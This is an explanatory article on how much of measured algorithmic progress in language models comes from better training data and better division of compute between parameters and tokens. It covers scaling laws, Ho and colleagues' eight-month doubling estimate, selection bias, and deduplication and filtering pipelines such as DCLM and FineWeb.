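# How much of measured algorithmic progress in language models comes from better data and better use of compute?

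## What does it mean that language models need less compute than before?

Algorithmic progress in language models is the decline over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Over the same years, developers also cleaned their training text, acquired new kinds of it, and changed how they divided computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Each of these changes lowers the computation required, so the yearly rate includes their effects as well as those of new algorithms,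 although many readers have taken such figures as a measure of new algorithms alone.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and N is the number of parameters. Its training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. In pretraining, the stage that most of these estimates concern, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called the optimizer then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. These two steps repeat across the whole training text.

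Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the process takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that most of the field still uses:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The approximation leaves out some smaller groups of operations, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*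 (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared it with itemized counts for six models and found a difference of at most about 10%.

C is the compute used in one training run. It excludes earlier trial runs and any compute another model used to generate the training text.

### Loss and the scaling law

The standard measure of performance in pretraining is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token across a text. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss instead, called perplexity. This model has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

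The largest developers still use loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss trend of Anthropic's models, after OpenAI had done the same, and noted that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. It also depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens, so two losses are comparable only when the text and the tokenization are the same.

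As models and training texts grow, loss falls in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and proposed this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because many different words can sensibly follow the same sentence opening. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, since a small model cannot represent every regularity in the text. B/D^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

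In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of the original paper's charts. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling N reduces the parameter penalty by about 21%, and doubling D reduces the data penalty by about 22%. For a model with GPT-3's size and token count, the formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.06 and a data penalty of 0.13, in addition to the 1.82 that remains at any scale.

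Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens doubles the compute, but the benefit differs. With GPT-3's parameter and token counts as the starting point, doubling the tokens would lower the predicted loss by 0.030, while doubling the parameters would lower it by only 0.013. The compute-optimal allocation is the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers often deliberately train small models on far more text than this optimum because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

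The five constants are specific to a particular way of building models and a particular body of text, so a better architecture or cleaner text changes them. But the formula has no separate variable for text quality, so a token of spam adds as much to D as a token of an encyclopedia article.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2.5 × 10²⁰. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4×, the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed for the same performance.

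The measure gives researchers a common unit for improvements that they would otherwise report as accuracy on one test and perplexity on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure for calculating it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers first record the performance of a model trained with compute C, both with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the higher score. The gain is C′/C. Davidson and colleagues applied this to additions made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They cautioned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not make a model as useful overall as five times the training compute would. A larger training run tends to help with most tasks, whereas a calculator helps with sums.

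Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen baseline. The two are multiplied because developers have more operations available and each operation achieves more. A developer who uses 10²¹ FLOP with the new method from the example has an effective compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to do as well. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked what it would take to scale up 2012 models to later performance with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

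A single multiplier can describe an efficiency gain only if the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at compute C. If f is constant, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute shows the same curve for both methods, with the new one shifted to the left. If f grows with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and the horizontal gap between the curves widens as compute increases. A method might save a factor of 4 at 10²¹ FLOP and a factor of 8 at 10²³, so any figure for its gain must include the scale. Measured efficiency can then rise simply because developers train larger models, without any new invention.

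### Logarithms and log shares

If a second improvement in the example has a gain of 2.5×, it reduces the compute requirement from 2.5 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and the two together have a gain of 4 × 2.5 = 10. How much of the progress is due to each?

The number of operations each change saves depends on the order in which the changes are applied, because the first one reduces a larger total. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition: log 4 + log 2.5 = log 10. A factor's log share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. For the fourfold improvement, that is log 4/log 10, or 60%.

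| Way of dividing the credit | 4× improvement | 2.5× improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Operations saved, 4× first | 83% | 17% |
| Operations saved, 2.5× first | 33% | 67% |
| Log share, either order | 60% | 40% |

A factor's log share can differ from the fraction of the total gain that would be lost without it. In the example, the 2.5× improvement has a log share of 40%, but removing it would reduce the total gain from 10× to 4×, a 60% drop. The shares also add up only if the gains multiply, and in experiments they don't always. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes that they had first measured one at a time, the combination saved less compute than the product of the separate gains. The separate logarithms then add up to more than the logarithm of the total gain, so one has to scale them down before calling them shares.

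### What the remainder contains

Researchers can only estimate algorithmic progress across the whole field indirectly. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models, together with each model's parameter count, token count and publication date, and fitted a scaling law with an added trend over time. The trend captures any improvement that the parameter and token counts do not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that labor and capital do not explain. The method gives a total that can include the effects of several quite different causes, but it does not identify them.

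The most familiar reason models need less compute is a better model recipe, which consists of the architecture, optimizer, initialization (the parameters' starting values) and training schedule. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is one such change. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that pairs recipes and text collections from different years, treats the recipe and the training text as separate factors.

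Developers can also improve the text without changing the training recipe. Data curation means extracting the readable part of web pages, removing duplicates, filtering out poor pages and choosing the mixture of sources. If the model learns more from each remaining token, it reaches the same performance with fewer tokens, and training compute (about 6ND) falls.

Companies also create training data by paying people to write or check material and by using models to generate synthetic data. In distillation, a smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's training compute can be very low for its capabilities, partly because the count omits the compute used for the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its dataset for this reason.

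Finally, developers can lower the loss by dividing the same compute budget C differently between parameters and tokens, without a new architecture or better text. An estimate based only on C will count this improvement as algorithmic progress.

"Algorithmic progress" is an awkward name for such a mixture. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method could not separate better data from better use of data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that gains from better data are much larger than those from most recent changes to architectures and optimizers. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI called the older term "probably a bit of a misnomer" and used "software progress" instead, which covers all growth in compute-equivalent gains, whether it comes from data, allocation or new methods.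 It excludes cheaper or faster chips, which let a developer run more operations but do not change how many operations a given level of performance requires.

The composition of the remainder matters because economists and forecasters use the remainder to infer the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency; if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. If AI systems take over AI research, more efficient software would let the same chips supply more research effort, which would improve the software again. Forecasters treat r above 1 as the condition for this loop to speed up by itself. Inferring r this way assumes that the remainder came from research. If firms bought part of it as data, or obtained it by running known methods at larger scale, researchers achieved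 less than the total suggests and the true r is lower. Text filters that researchers devised and tested do count as returns to research, since more research effort could plausibly produce more of them.

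## How do better data and better allocation get into the estimates?

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from models that different developers trained in different years for their own purposes. Nobody varied one factor while holding the rest fixed, so researchers have to separate the factors' effects statistically. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study is the best-known attempt, and its equations show where cleaner training text or a better division of compute enters the estimate.

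### The equation behind the eight months

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and kept the 231 models with all the figures the analysis needed. The scores come from three tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 use the same held-out Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of newspaper text.

They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

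N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

If β′ is 0.69, for example, a token in a model published one year later counts as two tokens. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the equation that they fitted:

L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year = α × α′ and β_year = β × β′. The main version sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it well, and lets A and B differ between the tests.

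The doubling times follow from the fitted constants. Effective data double in T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2 years, and effective parameters in T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

In the first version of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.040 and β_year at 0.036, so effective data grew at a rate of 0.90 a year. They estimated α at 0.068 and α_year at 0.004, so effective parameters grew at only 0.06 a year. Together these rates add up to 0.96, which means a doubling every 8.7 months. They also refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of the models and reported a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

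For the conference version, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and fixed errors, and the median fell to 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling the different forms of the equation they tried gave 7.5 months (90% interval about 2 to 22), which is the familiar "about eight months" figure.

The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. At 7.5 months per doubling, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues pointed out that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data.

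### Where better text enters

Suppose a developer removes spam and duplicates from its web text, and each remaining token now lowers the loss as much as two did before. D does not reflect this improvement, so the new model has a lower loss than its N and D predict. The model also has a later date, and only the year trends can account for the difference. A better optimizer that doubled what the model learned from each token would have the same effect on the estimates.

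One can write effective data as D_eff = q_text × q_recipe × D, where q_text is the quality of the text and q_recipe is how well the training method uses it. The fitted rate β′ is then the sum of the growth rates of q_text and q_recipe. The fit determines only that sum, because any split of it matches the data equally well. Ho and colleagues therefore could not separate the two, and their measured reductions in compute include both.

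The year trends also include the effects of changes that are neither better text nor better training methods. Switching from whole words to pieces of words cut perplexity by about 30% in one older recurrent network, and reformatting the test text can change it by about 10%. Newer models can also use more preceding text for each prediction. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly effect of this longer context on loss could be 10–60% as large as that of all measured algorithmic progress.

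The estimate also depends on how D is defined. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues define it as the size of the training text, regardless of how many times the model went through it. Ten passes therefore use ten times the compute of one pass but leave D unchanged. When they instead counted every token seen in training, the median doubling time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0 months (95% interval 0.9 to 22). Some papers in the sample report 100 to 1,000 passes. If these were mostly older models trained on small texts, counting the repeats would raise their compute and make later models look more efficient.

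### The split between parameter and data efficiency

Since the equation has one trend for parameters and another for data, it seems to offer at least a partial answer about data. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of well-known models using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages what each factor contributes over all the orders in which one could add the factors. These are four of the 12 pairs in the first version:

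| Pair of models | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

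An LSTM is an improved kind of recurrent network, the type of architecture that the transformer replaced. In all 12 pairs, data efficiency makes up 87–89% of the two efficiency columns combined. The conference version leaves out the parameter efficiency column because its values were almost always 0%.

"Data efficiency" here includes anything that helps a model learn more per token, such as a better optimizer, so the estimates don't show that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. For example, the method counts most of the efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer as data efficiency, even though this is a change of architecture.

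The split is also unstable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called the split "pretty weak evidence" because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameter efficiency. The overall rate was much more stable because the two trends can substitute for each other. Refits with a higher α_year had a lower β_year, and the sum of the two was positive in about 95% of refits, although neither trend was statistically significant by itself in the first version.

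The prediction tests in the conference version show the same problem. Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the equation to the others, and predicted the loss of the missing one. The lowest average squared error was 0.047 with both trends, 0.047 without the trend in parameter efficiency, 0.046 without the trend in data efficiency, and 0.063 without either. This is good evidence for some trend over time, but the sample provides almost no evidence on whether the trend is in data efficiency or parameter efficiency.

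Some of the fits give separate trends for parameter efficiency and data efficiency that are hard to believe. When D is the number of tokens seen, the central estimates imply that parameter efficiency fell by about 40% a year while data efficiency rose almost fiftyfold.

### Models trained on the benchmarks' own text

WikiText and Penn Treebank each include a fixed training text and a test text. For years, researchers compared architectures by training them on the training text and reporting their perplexity on the test text. Researchers who do this cannot filter the web better or find new sources, so any gain has to come from the recipe or from the way the test is run.

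Ho and colleagues classified about 85% of their models as trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 2% as trained on neither, and the remaining 13% or so as trained on both. Using only the first group, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months (90% interval 1.7 to 12.6), close to the 6.1 months for the full sample.

The 85% is only an upper limit on the share of models whose training text could not improve, so it doesn't show that better data contributed very little to the result. It can include models that trained on a large web collection first and on the benchmark text afterwards. Ho and colleagues noted that most models in the sample had a larger pretraining text, which would mean that fewer than half trained on the benchmark text alone.

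Still, these models affect whether a data share from another study can be applied to the 22,000-fold figure. Better curation might account for most of the gain in an experiment with web text, but the same share could be too high for a sample in which many models could not be trained on better text.

### Loss on a fixed text or benchmark scores

The choice of test also affects how much of an improvement in data gets measured. Perplexity on WikiText measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, so models score better when their training text resembles Wikipedia.

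Ho and colleagues cite an example from the developers of the Pile, a public collection of training text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile had a WikiText perplexity of 5.59, while the same model trained on the same amount of filtered web text had a perplexity of 8.27. Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so changing the text matched almost four years of progress on their measure. Part of that gain comes from the Pile including Wikipedia, which is also the source of the WikiText test.

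The match between training and test text can also hide progress. Early models that trained on WikiText's own training articles had nearly ideal training data for the test. A later model trained on general web pages lacked this advantage, even if its data was more useful for other purposes. GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, and Ho and colleagues expect that this worsened its WikiText score.

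*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares training collections directly, so it could not use loss on one fixed text. It used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. On this measure, it found the Pile less efficient than OpenWebText, a smaller and older collection of pages linked from Reddit. The suggested explanation is that the Pile's scientific papers, computer code and patents do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile therefore looks like a large improvement on one measure and a decline on another, although the two comparisons used different baselines.

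Benchmark scores generally reflect more of the gains from better data, because developers choose text to make models more capable and the benchmarks test some of those capabilities. But developers may also select text that resembles the benchmark questions, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch AI expects this to make progress look somewhat faster than it is, but not by a large factor, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

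### Does better allocation count as algorithmic progress?

Better allocation should affect the estimates differently from better text, because N and D both appear in the equation. A model with a quarter of GPT-3's parameters and four times its training tokens would use the same compute, but its predicted loss is 0.016 lower with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. In an equation with those constants, the changes in N and D would account for the whole improvement, so none of it would be included in the year trend.

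The method should work this way in principle, but it does not with the constants that Ho and colleagues estimated. In the corrected version, the exponent is 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data. Cutting the parameters to a quarter then raises the parameter term by 12%, while quadrupling the text lowers the data term by only 4%. The loss falls only if the data term is about three times as large as the parameter term. The two terms are nearly equal at the smallest scale in the sample, and the parameter count would have to grow more than a millionfold to reach that ratio. For most models, then, the fitted equation wrongly predicts that using fewer parameters and more text in these proportions would raise the loss. If a developer made this change, the model would do better than predicted, and the difference would be counted in the year trend after all. Ho and colleagues warned that their estimates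 were not reliable enough to guide allocation.

The estimated compute saving from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 revision that gave more of the budget to training text, is a factor of 1.25 to 1.6. Even if all of that saving were included in the year trend, it would account for less than 5% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. A summary by Ho and colleagues equates the rule with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. That figure comes from a direct comparison of two scaling laws and relies on the larger savings in the first version of the paper, so it does not show that the rule is a visible part of the trend.

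An estimate that uses only total compute does absorb better allocation, because only the trend over time can account for the benefit. Ho and colleagues tried such an equation:

L = E + (A/C^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀))

The equation that uses only total compute gave doubling times of one to five months. Some of the extra speed could come from better allocation, since the ratio of tokens to parameters in the sample varies by more than five orders of magnitude. But the equation fits the data too poorly to show how much. Its estimated exponent was 0.004, which means that ten times the compute would reduce the loss above the floor E by only 1%. It also treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as equal to a model with 10¹² of each.

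### Later estimates

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores instead of perplexity and relate those scores to total training compute. Their estimates therefore include gains from better allocation and some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Allocation can also lower the measured rate of progress, because a developer who trains a small model far past the compute-optimal point uses more training compute to reach the same capability.

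One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to choose a narrow band of capability and plot the training compute of successive models that reach it. The slope shows how much the required compute falls each year. Ho and colleagues tried this in 2024 as a check on their main method. The compute needed to match the perplexity of Megatron-LM halved every 12 months, and that of ALiBi every 17 months, both slower than their main estimate.

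Aaron Scher applied the approach to benchmark scores in 2025 and found a median saving of 16× a year. Scher's best guess, which also drew on other evidence, was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The method is sensitive to individual models because each band contains only a few. If the first model in a band was unusually inefficient, an ordinary successor will look like a large advance. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

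In 2025 Ho and other colleagues addressed a different problem: most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its main method estimated algorithmic progress at 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across families of models. A simpler regression gave 20× (7× to 40×), and direct comparisons of models gave about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

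*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI lists the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress as 3× a year.

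| Estimate | Measure of performance | Central estimate per year | Interval | Includes gains from allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity on fixed texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | Only by leakage |
| Scher, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 16× (best guess 20×) | 2× to 200× (80%, for the best guess) | Yes |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) | Yes |
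| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | Yes |

The interval for the 2024 study is wider here than in the original paper because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data. All four intervals include every rate from 2× to 40× a year, so the higher central estimates do not show that progress has accelerated. The later studies also cover different years and count more kinds of improvement.

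None of these four estimates separates better text from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a fast rate even without distilled models, so distillation is unlikely to explain all of it. However, developers do not always disclose how they made their training data, so some distilled models may not have been excluded. In 2026, Anson Ho guessed a rate of about 10× a year, counting post-training compute as well, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

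### Selection bias

All these studies share a deeper problem, which comes from how developers choose their compute budgets. Some developers have better methods and text than others, and developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. The 2024 equation assumes that all models published at the same time benefit from equally good methods and text.

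Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to the estimate. Whitfill added a term ε for how much better or worse a developer is than the average for its year. To keep the algebra short, the note ignores the parameter term and sets E to zero. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The rate of progress is β_year/β. Researchers cannot observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. This biases the estimate of β only if ε is correlated with D after accounting for the date, in which case the estimate includes part of the effect of ε.

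Suppose that developers with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can already beat their competitors without more. The models trained on the most data then tend to have the worst methods, so more data appears to help less than it does, and the estimated β is too low. This makes the estimated rate of progress too high, because β is in its denominator and because the year trend includes part of the gain from growing datasets. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the estimated β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

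Whitfill thought the correlation could be positive or negative. Data curation could make it negative, because filtering leaves fewer tokens and makes each one more useful. It could be positive because large companies can often afford both more text and better filters.

To indicate the size of this bias, Whitfill compared estimates of β. Experiments that keep the method fixed, and so avoid the bias, gave about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Dividing β_year by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the rate of progress about nine times slower. This factor applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiplier, so a doubling time of eight months becomes six years, and the 22,000-fold gain over nine years becomes about threefold.

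Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues explain that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which it is hard to tell different exponents apart.

The missing floor E may also help explain the gap. At GPT-3's scale, most of the loss is the floor, so the formula with a floor predicts that 1% more data lowers the total loss by only about 0.024%, even though its exponent is 0.366. An equation without a floor would need an exponent of about 0.024 to match this. The effect is weaker for smaller models, so the floor probably explains only part of the gap. But leaving it out would shrink β and β_year together, so their ratio would change by much less than a factor of nine. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor hardly changed their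 exponents. However, their estimated floor for WikiText-103 was zero, so that check was only weak evidence against the explanation.

Whitfill also ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill advised against taking the exact values seriously, but they show that moderate correlations can change the estimate by a factor of two or more in either direction.

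In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Anson Ho accepted that the criticism was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 paper, but still thought a rate of several times per year was plausible because different methods and individual cases support it. But agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate that compares models whose developers chose their own budgets. Adding more such models would narrow the intervals but not remove the bias. Whitfill mainly suggested experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves.

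## How much compute do deduplication and filtering save, and does the saving last at larger scale?

Much of the web consists of menus, spam and copies of other pages. Removing this text before training has reduced compute by a measured factor of about 2 to 7. Most of these measurements come from small models, for which far more web text was available than they needed. When text is scarce, removing some of it saves less compute, and with a large enough compute budget it can be worse than keeping everything.

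### From web pages to training text

Most public training datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. For *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from pages archived up to 2022 and tested many ways of turning them into a training set. For each model size, they fixed the architecture and training settings and changed only the text. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 benchmarks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

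The pipeline begins with text extraction. Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page keeps menus and other boilerplate. Li and colleagues instead extracted the text from the original HTML with a better tool, which raised the CORE score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to 24.1.

Simple rules then drop pages that are clearly unsuitable. DCLM uses the rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb. One rule keeps only English pages. Another drops pages in which too many lines or phrases repeat, since a model soon learns to predict repeated text and gains little from more of it. A third requires at least two very common words, such as "the" or "of", which removes lists of keywords. Part of the saving from the language rule comes from specializing in English, because the benchmarks are mostly in English and training on other languages uses compute without raising the scores much.

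Some filtering rules remove much more text than others for the same benefit. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested the rules behind C4, an older web dataset, on a sentence-completion benchmark. The most effective single rule dropped lines without closing punctuation, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules together removed about 7% and raised the score more than that rule did alone.

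The next step is deduplication. A second copy of a page costs as much to process as the first and teaches the model less. Exact copies are easy to find, but many copies differ in a date or a header. A common method for finding these near-copies, MinHash, converts every run of five words in a page into a number and stores the smallest one. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals s, the share of their combined five-word runs that appear in both. Penedo and colleagues used 112 different conversions in 14 groups of 8, and treated two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

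1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 77% when s is three quarters and only 5% when s is a half.

In a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues removed 26% of a 76-billion-token pool as duplicates, and CORE rose from 24.7 to 26.8. Removing more duplicates does not always help. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which often cover the same sites. This cut their text from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the model. In one snapshot from 2013, the text that survived contained more advertisements and keyword lists than the text they had removed, and it produced a worse model. Good pages probably stay online longer, so they reappear in later snapshots and the procedure deletes them from the older ones. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

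Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found a similar pattern in DCLM's text. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.4 on CORE after training on a random sample, but 41.7 when they removed all near-copies before sampling. Pages with many copies tended to be better.

In DCLM, a small classifier then scores the remaining pages, looking only at single words and pairs of neighboring words. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish 200,000 good examples from 200,000 ordinary web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. The good examples were synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this step raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1. In a comparison on a smaller model, the classifier also beat more elaborate filters, including one that used a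 language model to assess whether each page would be helpful.

Finally, developers choose a mixture of sources, such as web pages, Wikipedia, books and code. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with text from other sources, CORE rose by 2.2 points if the web text was C4, but fell by 1.2 points if it was DCLM's filtered text. The filtered text was still weak in code and mathematics, so they added collections of both to the training data for their largest model.

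Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran DCLM's code on a random sample of 670 million tokens and recorded how much text each filter keeps:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English rule alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and classifier | 2.1% |

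The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the full pool. This share is lower than in the sample, probably because a larger pool contains more duplicates.

### How large is the saving?

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. A smaller run on 280 billion tokens reached 51%, while Llama 2 7B scored 46% with seven times the compute.

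These comparisons exaggerate what better text alone can save. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, when about 20 per parameter would have been compute-optimal, so the last trillions of tokens added little. With the scaling-law constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, going from the DCLM model's size and token count to those of Llama 3 8B lowers the loss only as much as a 2.6-fold increase in compute would if it were well allocated between parameters and tokens. The remaining factor of about 2.5 in the compute saving comes from Meta's choice to overtrain. The same calculation reduces the sevenfold saving over Llama 2 to about fourfold. Meta's models also differ from the DCLM models in their training recipes.

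A comparison within the study avoids most of these problems. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages that Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb with a classifier. After about 280 billion tokens, the model scored 41.9 on CORE and 37.3% on MMLU. The same model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored slightly higher on both with half as many tokens. DCLM-Baseline therefore reduced the compute needed by a little more than 2× compared with another heavily filtered dataset.

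The older datasets' scores are closer together. At 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, C4 scored 34.2 on CORE, Dolma 35.0, RedPajama 35.3 and RefinedWeb 36.9. Doubling the training tokens raised CORE by 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu and 4.8 points with DCLM-Baseline, so the 2.7-point spread among the older datasets is smaller than the gain from one doubling. This comparison is rough, partly because the learning rate differed between the two sets of runs. By the same comparison, the 4.4 points from DCLM's classifier are equivalent to about one doubling or a little more.

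Gundlach and colleagues ran no dataset experiments of their own, but they infer from the DCLM results that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. They say the DCLM study claims a 10× gain for DCLM-Baseline, higher than the 6.6× and 7× for the two Llama comparisons. On a log scale, a 3× gain would be about 11% of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and a 7× gain about 19%, although many models in their sample could not have benefited from better web text.

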